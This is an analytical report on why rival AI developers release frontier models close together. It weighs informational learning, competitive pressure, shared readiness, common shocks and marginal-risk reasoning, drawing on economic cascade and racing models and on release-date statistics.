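# Distinguishing informational learning from competitive pressure in AI developers' follow-on releases

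## Why releases that come close together have several possible explanations

AI companies often release their most capable systems, known as frontier models, close together. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, a general model aimed at businesses, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. IBM, an Anthropic partner, reported that Anthropic launched first and OpenAI followed within an hour; the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) put the launches minutes apart. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

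A follow-on release is a developer's release of a model soon after a rival released one of comparable capability. Such releases matter for safety because the follower may have treated the rival's launch as evidence that the risk is acceptable. Before a launch, a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A rival already selling a similar model has presumably judged that it is, and the follower may give that judgement more weight than its own test results. In what economists call an information cascade, later actors set aside their own evidence because earlier actors' choices outweigh it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews some thirty years of theory on the subject. A cascade of releases could leave a whole industry confident about a risk that only the first one or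 two developers had assessed for themselves. The timing of the releases on 5 February is consistent with a cascade, but also with several explanations in which no developer changed its mind about risk.

### Four explanations for one pair of launches

Informational learning occurs when a rival's release, or its aftermath, changes a developer's beliefs. On this explanation, OpenAI took Anthropic's launch as a sign that a model this capable was safe enough to sell, and so released one it would otherwise have held back.

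Competitive pressure occurs when a rival's release changes the payoff from releasing now without changing beliefs about risk. Under this explanation, OpenAI was no less concerned about the risks than it had been the day before, but it expected to lose programmers to Opus 4.6 if it released its own model later. The trade press mostly interpreted the releases this way. Fortune (2026) wrote of "dueling releases", and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, called AI-powered coding one of the most closely watched races in the field.

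One possible explanation is shared readiness, in which developers finish similar models at about the same time because they use similar methods, chips and data. In this account, OpenAI and Anthropic had each been improving an earlier model by similar means, and both happened to finish at the start of February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2, and that work almost certainly began before Anthropic's announcement.

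A common shock is an outside event, such as a government request or an industry conference, that moves several developers' release dates at once. In this case, a possible common shock is the Super Bowl, the American football final, which was on the following Sunday. Both companies may have wanted a new model in the news before the broadcast. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reported that both were due to air advertisements during the game, and their executives had spent the week trading insults in public.

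The Super Bowl also shows how easily these explanations can overlap. Neither company controlled the date of the game, which makes it a common shock, but both had reason to aim for it because they were competing for the same customers. Readiness overlaps with the other explanations too, since a developer can respond quickly to a rival only if it already has something nearly finished.

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts existing theories of business imitation into two families: firms follow others they believe are better informed (informational learning), or they follow to keep level with rivals (competitive pressure). Shared readiness and common shocks fall outside this scheme because they involve no imitation. If either explains OpenAI's launch, OpenAI would have launched on the same day even if Anthropic had released nothing that week.

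### When the harm is already available

None of the four explanations covers marginal-risk reasoning, the argument that a release adds little harm because comparable models are already available. A follower that reasons this way need not believe that its model is safe or fear for its sales. On 5 February, such a follower would have reasoned that GPT-5.3-Codex might well help someone break into computer systems, but that the same person could get the same help from Opus 4.6 that afternoon.

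This differs from learning because the baseline changes while the estimate of how much harm such models do stays the same. It also differs from competitive pressure, because a charity with no customers could make the same argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such model on the market leads to 100 units of harm a year and that two lead to 104. The follower can truthfully claim to add only 4 units. But if two developers each expect the other to release, both can claim to add only 4, which leaves 96 units that neither accounts for.

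The marginal-risk argument also requires the models to be comparable in the respect that matters. OpenAI's own account of its product would have weakened the argument, since Goldman reported a solid advance over rival systems in coding, along with unprecedented cybersecurity risks. If no earlier model could give the same help, that help was not already available. Not every comparison with rivals is marginal-risk reasoning. Anthropic's launch announcement claimed that Opus 4.6 had a safety profile as good as or better than that of any other frontier model. That claim is about the model's quality, whereas the marginal-risk argument would apply equally to a model with a poor safety profile if an equally poor one was already on sale.

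### What a developer can learn from a rival

A developer can learn several kinds of things from a rival's release, and most of them have nothing to do with danger. These lessons differ in what they are about and where they come from. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) distinguishes two sources from which people form expectations, the actions that others choose and the outcomes that others experience. Some economic models allow people to see only the actions.

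| The follower learns about | From the rival's decision to release | From what happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: how much harm a release causes | The rival's private tests probably found nothing that it judged unacceptable | Months of use bring many reports of misuse, or few |
| Tolerance: how users, press and regulators will react | The rival's lawyers and policy staff expected no serious trouble | Regulators open an inquiry, or leave the matter alone |
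| Technical feasibility | A model of this capability is possible at a price that customers will pay | Outside testers confirm the advertised performance, or fail to |
| Demand | The rival expected buyers | Customers sign up, or stay away |

Only learning about hazard supports the claim that a cascade in acceptable risk took place. A developer that watches a rival's launch pass without protest learns about tolerance, and may then release a model it considers as dangerous as before because it has learned that nobody will object. Lessons about feasibility and demand can also bring a release forward, but they change beliefs about engineering and sales, not about hazard. There is some reason to expect these kinds of learning to behave differently. *Decomposing Uncertainty and Its Effects on Imitation in Firm Exit Decisions*, a study of venture capital firms over 29 years, starts from the proposal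 that some types of uncertainty make firms less inclined to learn from others' moves, contrary to the usual assumption that uncertainty makes them more inclined to do so.

A rival's release decision and the outcome of that release provide different evidence about risk. The decision is evidence only to the extent that the rival would have decided otherwise on bad test results. If Anthropic was going to launch that week whatever its tests found, OpenAI could learn almost nothing about risk from the launch. Evidence from outcomes does not depend on the rival's motives in this way, but it takes time to arrive. Both kinds of evidence also concern another developer's model. Six months without incident for Opus 4.6 would reassure OpenAI about GPT-5.3-Codex only if the two models had similar capabilities and similar safeguards, meaning the tests, refusals, monitoring, access limits and security measures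 that a developer applies before and after release.

A developer can learn about hazard from a rival's launch without being in a cascade. If its own tests were reassuring and the launch reassured it further, it has not set any evidence aside. In a cascade, it would have released even if its test results had been worrying. The two cases look alike from outside because the developer releases in both. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, could separate cascades from mere uniformity of choice only by eliciting subjects' beliefs as well as recording their choices.

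### The identification problem

An identification problem arises when different causes produce the same data, so that no one can tell from the data alone which cause was at work. The econometrician Charles Manski named the version that applies here the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) explains it with a person in front of a mirror. The person and the image move together, and an observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or some outside stimulus moves both.

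Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to what the others do, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or because they have similar characteristics and face similar conditions, which he calls a correlated effect. Informational learning and competitive pressure are endogenous effects. So is marginal-risk reasoning, since the follower's argument depends on the rival's model being on the market. Shared readiness and common shocks are correlated effects.

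More data would not settle the matter, as a simple model shows. Let *y* be the capability of the best model that a developer has on sale, *m* the average of *y* across all developers, and *z* the state of the methods and chips that they share. Suppose that each developer follows the rule *y* = *βm* + *γz*, where *β* measures its response to the others and *γ* the direct effect of technical progress. Averaging over developers gives *m* = *βm* + *γz*, and therefore *m* = *γz*/(1 − *β*), provided that *β* is less than 1. If released capability rises by two units for every unit of technical progress, the developers might be ignoring one another (*β* = 0, *γ* = 2) or responding strongly to one another (*β* = 0.5, *γ* = 1). The data can identify only the ratio *γ*/(1 − *β*), and more releases would only make the estimate of that ratio more precise. This is a simplified form of one of the cases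 in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991). Even a researcher who knew *β* would not know how much of it was learning and how much was fear of losing customers.

Manski's paper also shows that a researcher who does not already know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour. The press treated OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair on 5 February, but the launch times do not show whether OpenAI's managers were watching Anthropic, watching Google or following their own schedule.

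Recent statistical work has found ways around the problem, but only under demanding conditions. *Who Matters to Whom? (2026)* restates the basic requirement that, to determine how an individual responds to its peers, researchers need a source of variation that affects the individual only through those peers, unless they assume the form of the response in advance. For AI, that would mean an event that delayed Anthropic's model without otherwise affecting OpenAI's readiness, customers or beliefs. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes (2025)* shows that knowing the order in which people acted helps, especially in large networks, but that the gain is less reliable in small groups whose members share unobserved influences. Frontier AI developers are a small group with many shared influences, and the order in which they announce releases may differ from the order in which they decided on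 them, which isn't public.

Release times still support some modest conclusions. Manski recommends asking first what the data exclude with no added assumptions, and only then what each further assumption adds. On 5 February, nothing happened to Opus 4.6 in the hour after its launch that OpenAI could have learned from, so the aftermath of that launch cannot explain OpenAI's release. OpenAI also could not have done its safety work in response to the launch. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, treats the model as having High capability in biology and applies the set of safeguards already in use for other GPT-5 models. An hour was enough time for OpenAI to give final approval or choose the minute at which to publish. Any further conclusion requires assumptions about lead time, the time between the decision to release and the release itself, and about whether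 OpenAI knew beforehand that Anthropic's launch was coming. If it did know, both learning from Anthropic's decision and competitive pressure could have influenced OpenAI days or weeks before the launch.

### Two questions that define the answer

A claim about what caused a follow-on release is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Two questions therefore distinguish learning from competitive pressure. Would the follower have released at the same time, with the same safeguards, if the rival's release had revealed nothing new about risk? And would it have done so if the rival's release had not threatened to take any of its business?

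The words "then" and "with those safeguards" matter because a rival can change the timing or safeguards of a release that would have happened anyway. In response to a rival, a developer might cut two weeks of testing from a release already due that month, or keep its planned date but drop a limit on who could use the model.

If removing the news would have changed the release but removing the commercial threat would not, the cause was informational learning, provided the news concerned hazard and outweighed the developer's own evidence. The reverse pattern points to competitive pressure. If removing either one would have changed the release, the follower needed both the reassurance and the competitive pressure. If removing either one alone would have changed nothing, the explanation could be shared readiness, a common shock, or a follower for whom the reassurance or the threat would have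 been enough by itself. Removing both at once would change the release in the last case but not in the first two. It would also leave the release unchanged if the follower relied on marginal-risk reasoning, so identifying that explanation requires asking whether the follower would have released if the rival's model had not been available to the public.

Nobody can rerun 5 February without the news or the threat, so the answers have to come from evidence about what people believed and wanted at the time. Manski reached much the same view of social research in general, and urged economists to run controlled experiments and ask people how they perceive their interactions.

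Distinguishing these explanations matters because they call for different remedies. If a developer has read too much into a rival's launch, better evidence can correct the mistake, such as shared test results, prompt incident reports, or a plain statement from the rival that it released despite doubts. Such evidence doesn't remove a commercial incentive. A company that already believes its model is risky, but expects to lose customers by waiting, will release it anyway. Changing its behaviour requires changing its incentives, for example through a rule that also binds its rivals or liability for the harm. Under shared readiness, persuading one developer to wait does not slow the others. A developer that relies on marginal-risk reasoning may accept every finding about the danger of such models and still release its own, so a regulator who wants to influence it has to act before the first release.

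## What formal models predict under each explanation

In some formal economic models, learning leads firms to decide at almost the same moment, while in others rivalry keeps their releases far apart. These models do not support the rule that a follower that releases within days is racing and one that releases after months has been learning.

### A cascade in three releases

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the basic cascade model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another, in a fixed order, whether to adopt something. Each has one private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year and called the result herd behaviour.

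To apply this to releases, suppose a new class of AI models is either safe for every developer or unsafe for every developer, with even odds before anyone runs a test. Each developer's test gives the right answer 70% of the time. A developer releases if it thinks its model is more likely safe than unsafe, and follows its own test if the odds are exactly even.

| Developer | What it has seen | Probability of "safe" after a good test | Probability of "safe" after a bad test |
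|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 70%: releases | 30%: holds back |
| Second | One release | 84%: releases | 50%: holds back |
| Third | Two releases | 93%: releases | 70%: releases |
| Fourth | Three releases | 93%: releases | 70%: releases |

The first two developers release only after good tests, so the third can infer two good results from their releases. If its own test is bad, that cancels one of the good results, and the other still puts the probability of safety at 70%. The third developer therefore releases regardless of its own test result, so the fourth learns nothing from that release. The fourth and every later developer make the same calculation.

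Suppose the models are unsafe. There is a 9% chance that the first two tests both wrongly come out good, which starts a cascade of releases, and a 49% chance that both correctly come out bad, which starts a cascade of holding back. In the remaining 42% of cases, the two results cancel and the next two developers start afresh. The probability that a mistaken cascade of releases eventually begins is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. That cascade would continue through a hundred developers, even though their pooled test results would almost certainly have revealed the danger.

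The rule for ties affects these figures but not the conclusion. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that people toss a coin when the odds are even, which makes a second release weaker evidence of a good test. After a bad test, the third developer then puts the probability of safety at only 57%, which is still enough for it to release, and the probability of a mistaken cascade rises to about 25%. The handful of frontier developers would be enough for a cascade to start. With the tie rule used here, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that fewer than four people on average act on their own evidence before a cascade starts, even if that evidence is barely better than guesswork.

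Once a cascade has started, further releases don't strengthen beliefs, so twenty releases provide no more assurance than two. One bad public report, as accurate as a single developer's test, could end the sequence, because the next developer to get a bad test would be back at even odds and would hold back. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch contrast this fragility with conformity that comes from sanctions, or from payoffs that depend on what others do, which grows stronger as more people join. An industry that changed course after one modest piece of bad news would fit a cascade better than a race.

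The model fits AI imperfectly. A developer that feared a catastrophe would want much better than even odds that release was safe. If it required 90%, the first developer would hold back even after a good test, which only brings it to 70%. Other developers could then learn nothing from its decision, so they would hold back too. A cascade of releases can start only if the first developer's own test was enough to justify release. The tests also have to be independent. Developers that run the same public benchmarks or hire the same outside testers will miss the same problems, so a second good result adds little evidence.

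### What a release reveals under competitive pressure

The cascade also requires that the earlier developers released because of their tests, and competition makes release depend less on tests. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. An observer therefore could not infer from such a firm's decision to race that it expected a good outcome.

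Suppose the cascade is changed so that each earlier developer had an even chance of being under so much pressure that it would release whatever its test showed. The probability of a release is then 0.85 if the model is safe and 0.65 if it is unsafe, instead of 0.7 and 0.3. After two releases, a third developer with a bad test would estimate a 42% chance that the model is safe and hold back. The fifth developer, having seen four releases, would be the first to override a bad test. A third developer that didn't account for the pressure would still calculate 70% and release despite its bad test.

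If a leader clearly rushed its launch, a follower that says the launch reassured it either misread the leader or released for some other reason.

### Learning from how a rival's model turns out

A follower can also wait and see what happens to the rival's model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analyze this kind of learning together with commercial rivalry. Two firms each have an AI model that is unsafe with probability *λ*. Each firm can release its model in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it and then decide whether to release it. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability *β*. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe model and pays a liability of *L* if its model proves unsafe.

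Releasing a model shows whether it is safe, because an unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period of its release. Everyone sees the catastrophe, and the firm withdraws the model. The correlation *ρ* between the two firms' risks ranges from 0, where the risks are independent, to 1, where the two models are either both safe or both unsafe. If one firm releases first and its model is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters.

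Suppose that a firm waited, that its own test came back clean, and that its rival's model proved safe. The remaining probability that its own model is unsafe is

*λ*(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *β*) / [(1 − *λ*) + *ρλ* + *λ*(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *β*)].

The numerator weighs the case in which the rival's model is safe, the follower's is not, and the test missed the problem. The other terms in the denominator weigh the case in which both models are safe. If the rival's model proved unsafe instead, that news alone would raise the follower's estimate from *λ* to *r* = *λ* + *ρ*(1 − *λ*). Its own clean test would then bring the estimate down to

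*r*(1 − *β*) / (1 − *rβ*).

When *ρ* = 0, both formulas reduce to the estimate from the firm's own test, so the firm learns nothing from the rival. When *ρ* = 1, the rival's outcome removes the firm's uncertainty.

The follower then compares its potential profit with its potential liability. Both are proportional to the share it can win, which is only 1 − *k* behind a safe rival, so a larger first-mover advantage reduces the follower's potential profit without changing the level of risk it will accept. It releases if the remaining risk is below 1/(1 + *L*).

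The table below takes *λ* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0.6 and *L* = 10, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%.

| What the follower knows | Risk if the test catches half of unsafe models (*β* = 0.5) | Risk if it catches three quarters (*β* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test was clean | 11.1%: holds back | 5.9%: releases |
| Its own test was clean and the rival's model proved safe | 4.2%: releases | 2.1%: releases |
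| Its own test was clean and the rival's model proved unsafe | 51.5%: holds back | 34.7%: holds back |

With the weaker test, the follower would not release on its own evidence, but the rival's good record adds enough evidence for it to do so. This is the plainest form of informational learning, but Choi and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis. They assume that if neither firm has released in the first period, each will release in the second after a clean test, and that assumption fails in the column for the weaker test.

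In the cases analysed, such as the one with the better test, a clean test is enough for the follower to release. Good news about a rival can therefore never cause a release, and only bad news changes what the follower does. Learning would appear only as releases withheld after a rival's accident, so a list of actual releases would not show it.

The follower can learn from a release only if another firm goes first. In the weaker test, with *k* = 0.7 and equal weight on the two periods, a firm identical to the follower would expect to lose 0.63 by releasing first, so it would not, and the follower would have nothing to learn from. Choi and colleagues consider only identical firms, but with their payoffs, a rival that faced half the liability would expect to gain 0.37 by releasing first and 0.30 by waiting. If the firms had different stakes, one could therefore release first and the other could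 learn from that release before following.

The assumption that an unsafe model causes visible harm at once matters just as much. Misuse or a rare failure might take years to surface. If an unsafe model had only a 30% chance of causing visible harm in the first period, seeing no such harm from the rival's model in that period would lower the follower's estimate from 11.1% to 9.3%, and the follower would still hold back. A few months without incident are weak evidence about the rarest and worst harms, and a follower that treated them as strong evidence would be making a mistake even without a cascade.

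A developer that releases its model even after a rival's has failed may be racing, or may have good reason to trust its own tests. With the same *λ*, *ρ* and *L*, a test that caught more than about 95% of unsafe models would justify that release.

### Racing to release first

Choi and colleagues isolate rivalry by considering a test that catches every unsafe model, so the firms have nothing to learn from each other. With *λ* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0.6, *k* = 0.7 and *L* = 4.7, and again with equal weight on the two periods, each firm expects to earn 0.43 if both test before releasing and 0.36 if both release untested. But a firm that releases early while the other tests expects 0.44, and the other expects 0.28.

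Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up worse off than if they had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Both firms put the danger at 20% throughout, so competitive pressure alone, without any learning, produces two releases in the same period.

That result depends on dividing time into two blocks. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) allows firms to move at any moment and shows that, in a market of two, the threat of preemption leaves the leader and the follower with equal profits. If leading were more profitable than following, one firm would move a little sooner to secure the lead, and this would continue until the advantage was gone. The result does not generally extend to markets with more firms. With two firms and little to gain from moving first,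 both adopting late and at the same time can be an equilibrium, so two simultaneous releases may indicate weak rivalry.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this approach to frontier models. In Qi's model, quality rises with development time at a diminishing rate, harm falls as quality rises, and the first firm to release takes a fixed share of the market. Qi concludes that both firms release at the earliest time when leading is as profitable as following. If the leader takes 70% of the market, that time is 0.38 units, whereas a monopolist would wait until 2.40.

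The claim that both firms release at that moment is doubtful. With the same numbers, splitting the market at 0.38 is worth about 0.15 to each firm, while letting the rival release first and following at 2.40 with a much better model is worth about 0.21. Either firm would rather follow than share an early launch, which suggests one early release and a second much later. Qi finds the same pattern in an extension where one firm develops faster than the other.

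The difference matters because clustering is the preprint's first testable prediction, and Qi describes four frontier releases in November 2025 as a striking confirmation of it. Even if the model did imply simultaneous release, those dates could not be evidence for preemption over learning, because the firms in the model already know exactly how much harm a release will do and have nothing to learn.

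Several of the other predictions have the same weakness. Qi expects the gaps between releases to shrink as more firms reach the frontier, but this would happen even if the firms didn't respond to one another. Three developers that each release every six months produce a release every two months on average, and six produce one a month. Qi also expects a firm with a large gain in capability to wait longer than one with a marginal improvement. Learning could have the same effect, since a developer whose model is far ahead can infer little about it from weaker models already on sale and has to rely on its own tests. Finally, Qi expects longer development cycles when there are fewer competitors, but developers would then also have fewer releases to learn from.

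A more useful prediction comes from Qi, who expects earlier releases in markets where customers find it hard to switch supplier, such as businesses that build their own software on a developer's model, than in markets for consumer chatbots. This lock-in increases the reward for being first but provides no information about hazard. The model of Choi and colleagues leads to the same test, since *k* strengthens the incentive to release early but does not appear in the follower's estimate of risk or its threshold. If followers hurried more where lock-in was stronger, and their models and tests were otherwise alike, competitive pressure would be the better explanation.

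A rival's release also gives a developer information about how capable the rival is. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, summarises earlier models in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which raises the risk, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In both cases the competitor has learned about the state of the race, but its beliefs about hazard have not changed, so any effect on its release date counts as competitive pressure.

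### Waiting for the rival to take the risk

Learning can also hold a developer back. If two models carry exactly the same risk (*ρ* = 1), one release reveals the truth about both, and each firm would prefer the other to run the experiment. Choi and colleagues derive the levels of risk at which this preference takes over. Suppose that the test catches three quarters of unsafe models, the liability is 10, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and the two periods count equally. Their formulas then give the following outcomes:

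- If the prior risk is below 10.7%, both firms release in the first period.
- Between 10.7% and 12.3%, one firm releases and the other waits to see what happens.
- Between 12.3% and 15.1%, neither firm releases in the first period, although they would earn more in total if at least one did.

In the middle range, the firm that waits makes a follow-on release a full period later, and only if the leader's model has proved safe. It could have released earlier but chose to wait and learn from its rival's release. A developer that held back a finished model until a competitor's had been in use for some months would fit this account. A researcher who searched only for quick responses would miss this kind of release.

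In the highest range, there is no release to observe. Informational learning can therefore reduce the number of early releases, which makes this learning harder to measure by counting how often one launch follows another.

### Why similar models do not settle the question

A researcher might try to detect learning by checking whether developers respond most to the rivals whose models most resemble their own, since a similar model provides better evidence. In the earlier example with the weaker test, raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.6 lowers the follower's estimate of risk after a rival's safe release from 11.1% to 4.2%.

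But similarity also increases the pressure to release early. In the example with a perfect test and a liability of 4.7, suppose *ρ* is 0. If the rival tests first, a firm earns slightly more by testing (0.48) than by releasing early (0.47). If the rival releases early, the firm earns more by also releasing early (0.41) than by testing (0.35). Both firms might test or both might release early, depending on what each expects of the other, and Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out. When *ρ* is 0.6, the only equilibrium is for both to release early. Similar models are more likely to both be safe, so the firms are more likely to compete directly, which is when a first mover benefits from its larger share.

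A finding that developers follow similar rivals most closely would thus fit both explanations. The effect of similarity can also reverse. Choi and colleagues show that once a rival's failure would outweigh a firm's own clean test, a further rise in correlation makes the firm less inclined to release alongside its rival, because it would learn more by waiting. The effect therefore depends on how good the developers' own tests are, which outsiders seldom know.

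Cases in which similarity and rivalry don't coincide would be more informative. For example, a public research institute with a similar model but different customers can learn from a commercial launch without losing business to it. A company that sells to the same customers but uses an unrelated technology faces competition from the launch but learns little from it about its own risks.

### Clusters without cascades or races

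The basic cascade model fixes the order of decisions, but developers choose when to release, and that choice alone can make decisions cluster. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) show that when people choose both what to do and when, their decisions cluster in a way that looks like a cascade, even though they are using their information efficiently.

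This can happen in a simple game. Two forecasters each hold a private number between 0 and 100, and each wants to predict the sum accurately and soon. Waiting hurts the one with the higher number more, so that forecaster goes first. Suppose the numbers are 80 and 50. The forecaster with 80 infers from the other's silence that the second number is below 80, guesses that it is about 40, and predicts 120. The forecaster with 50 can then work out that the total is 130 and has no reason to wait. If they had forecast at the same moment, each would have guessed 50 for the other's number, and they would have predicted 130 and 100. Choosing when to forecast brought their predictions closer together, though neither ignored any evidence or took anything from the other.

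Releases could follow a similar pattern. Suppose one developer gets very reassuring test results and launches early. Another has a finished model but middling results, and has been waiting for more evidence. It takes the launch as that evidence and releases within days. The follower has learned from its rival and has not responded to any threat to its sales. This is not a cascade, because the follower still gave its own test results their full weight. A short lag between releases is therefore compatible with learning, provided the follower had a model ready.

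Outside events can also lead firms to act at about the same time. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* models company disclosure. In the model, bad market news prompts firms to release their own information immediately, while good market news slows them down, so negative announcements cluster after bad market news. For AI, this resembles a common shock. To test for one, researchers could look for an event that preceded the first release in a cluster and check whether developers with little reason to watch one another released at the same time.

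### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares these predictions. The entries for learning and competitive pressure draw on the models above, and the rest follow mainly from how the explanations are defined. "Learning" here means learning about hazard. Firms outside the market are developers that do not compete for the same customers.

A rival's failure is the most revealing of these observations, but it needs careful interpretation. A follower that learns about hazard should hold back whether or not the rival withdraws its model. Marginal-risk reasoning implies that the follower can still release while the harmful model remains available, but this argument no longer applies if the rival withdraws it. Under competitive pressure, a withdrawal has mixed effects. In the formal model of Choi and colleagues, a firm with a safe model then has the market to itself, which makes selling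 the model more profitable. But the withdrawal also removes the threat that made an early release urgent.

The predictions for safeguards are less exact, because in most of these models a developer only chooses whether to release. Qi, however, models staged releases, in which a developer first gives access to a few users and learns from the results. A larger first-mover advantage shortens that first stage, because the developer loses more customers with each week of limited access.

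| Explanation | Lag | Order | Safeguards | After a rival's failure | Firms outside the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational learning | Short if the follower was ready and learns from the decision; long if it waits for results | The more confident developer, or the one with less at stake, goes first | Lighter where the rival's record is reassuring, heavier where it is not | Holds back or tests more, especially if the models are similar | Respond too, if their models are similar |
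| Competitive pressure | Anything from the same day to much later; shorter where customers are locked in | The faster developer tends to lead | Less testing and a shorter period of limited access | Does not become more cautious; release may be less urgent but more profitable | No response |
| Shared readiness | Depends on when each developer finishes | Whoever finishes first | As planned | No change | Release at about the same time if they use the same methods and chips |
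| Common shock | Releases bunch around the outside event | No consistent order | As planned, unless the event itself changes them | No change, unless the failure leads to a new outside event, such as a government order | Respond if the event affects them |
| Marginal-risk reasoning | Any time after a comparable model becomes available | Always follows a comparable release | No stronger than those on the comparable model | Still releases while the rival's model is available; the argument lapses if the rival withdraws it | Can use the same argument, even with no customers to lose |

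## What release dates can and cannot show

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts an average of one flagship release every eight days across seven large AI developers in the first half of 2026. At that pace, most launches come soon after a rival's, even if no developer is responding to another. Before treating a short gap as a response, a researcher needs to know how many short gaps chance would produce, and that number depends on what counts as a release.

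### Counting releases

Segreto's list has 67 text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. The dates come from the developers' own announcements and a public release timeline. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

Segreto warns that the eight-day figure is so short largely because it combines the schedules of many developers. In 2026 Anthropic averaged 29 days between flagships and OpenAI 35, and two developers at those rates together produce a launch every 16 days. Combining schedules explains less of the acceleration, because each developer's own gap has also shrunk. Since 2024, Anthropic's has fallen from 116 days to 29 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, about as steep a fall as the industry's. Segreto attributes part of this to developers issuing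 smaller updates more often instead of saving everything for an annual flagship.

The list omits at least one release. Its last Meta entry is Llama 4, from April 2025, but Axios reported the debut of Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026.

Other researchers have counted far more releases by using broader criteria. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers large language models (LLMs) from four companies. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

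| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagship models from seven developers, with same-day launches from one family counted once | March 2023 to July 2026 | 67 |
| GovAI | LLM releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | June 2018 to May 2026 | 375 |
| Raman and colleagues | Models on the LM Arena leaderboard from 59 organisations | March 2024 to September 2026 | 422 |

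These totals are not interchangeable. A researcher using GovAI's list would find many more launches close together than one using Segreto's, simply because GovAI's list has more launches per company.

The date of a single release can also be ambiguous. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported that Google was giving its new model to selected users but not yet to the public. The following week, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google had released Carbon, with cyber defenders getting access first. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* placed Carbon's release just under a month after Google presented Gemini 4 Argon, which also went to selected users at first. A count of only publicly available models would include no Google release on 28 October.

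Whether two models have "comparable capability" also depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, overhauled its main index the day before Carbon appeared, and Hospodářské noviny reported that Chinese open models dropped by tens of per cent overnight. A launch that counted as a follow-on release under the old index might not count under the new one, even though no model had changed.

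### How many coincidences chance produces

Suppose that five developers each launch eight models a year, on working days picked at random and without regard to one another. That makes 40 launches a year, close to the 43 that Segreto's count for 2026 implies over a full year. Any two developers have 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of launches, and each pair has a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same working day. Five developers form ten such twosomes, so the expected number of same-day pairs is

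10 × 64 / 250 ≈ 2.6 a year.

However, developers don't pick launch days at random. If they launch only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, 50 weeks contain 150 possible launch days, and the expected number of same-day pairs rises to 10 × 64 / 150, or about 4.3. Pairs in the same working week are more common, at about 13 a year. By chance alone, at least three different developers would launch in the same week slightly more than once a year, on average.

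On Tuesday 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family as its flagship. Gulf News' *Rival AI labs roll out cheaper, faster models* reported that the launches were within hours of each other, but not which came first. This is one same-day pair, or two if Sol and Luna count as separate launches. Including the launches of 5 February, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day at least twice in 2026.

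Two pairs among five developers is fewer than expected by chance. Both pairs involved OpenAI and Anthropic. With eight launches each, those two would coincide at least twice by chance in only about one year in 40. But a researcher who picked the two companies after noticing the coincidence should instead ask how often *any* two of the five would coincide that often, which is about one year in five. OpenAI and Anthropic also launch more often than the baseline assumes. At the rates Segreto measured, they would coincide at least twice by chance in about one year in ten, or one in five if they use only the 150 favoured days.

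Developers could have a real tendency to respond to each other's releases even if these numbers don't show it. By the usual 5% standard, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the five developers had at least six same-day pairs in a year, or at least nine if they keep to the favoured days. If rivalry added one or two pairs a year, nobody could detect it from one year of release dates.

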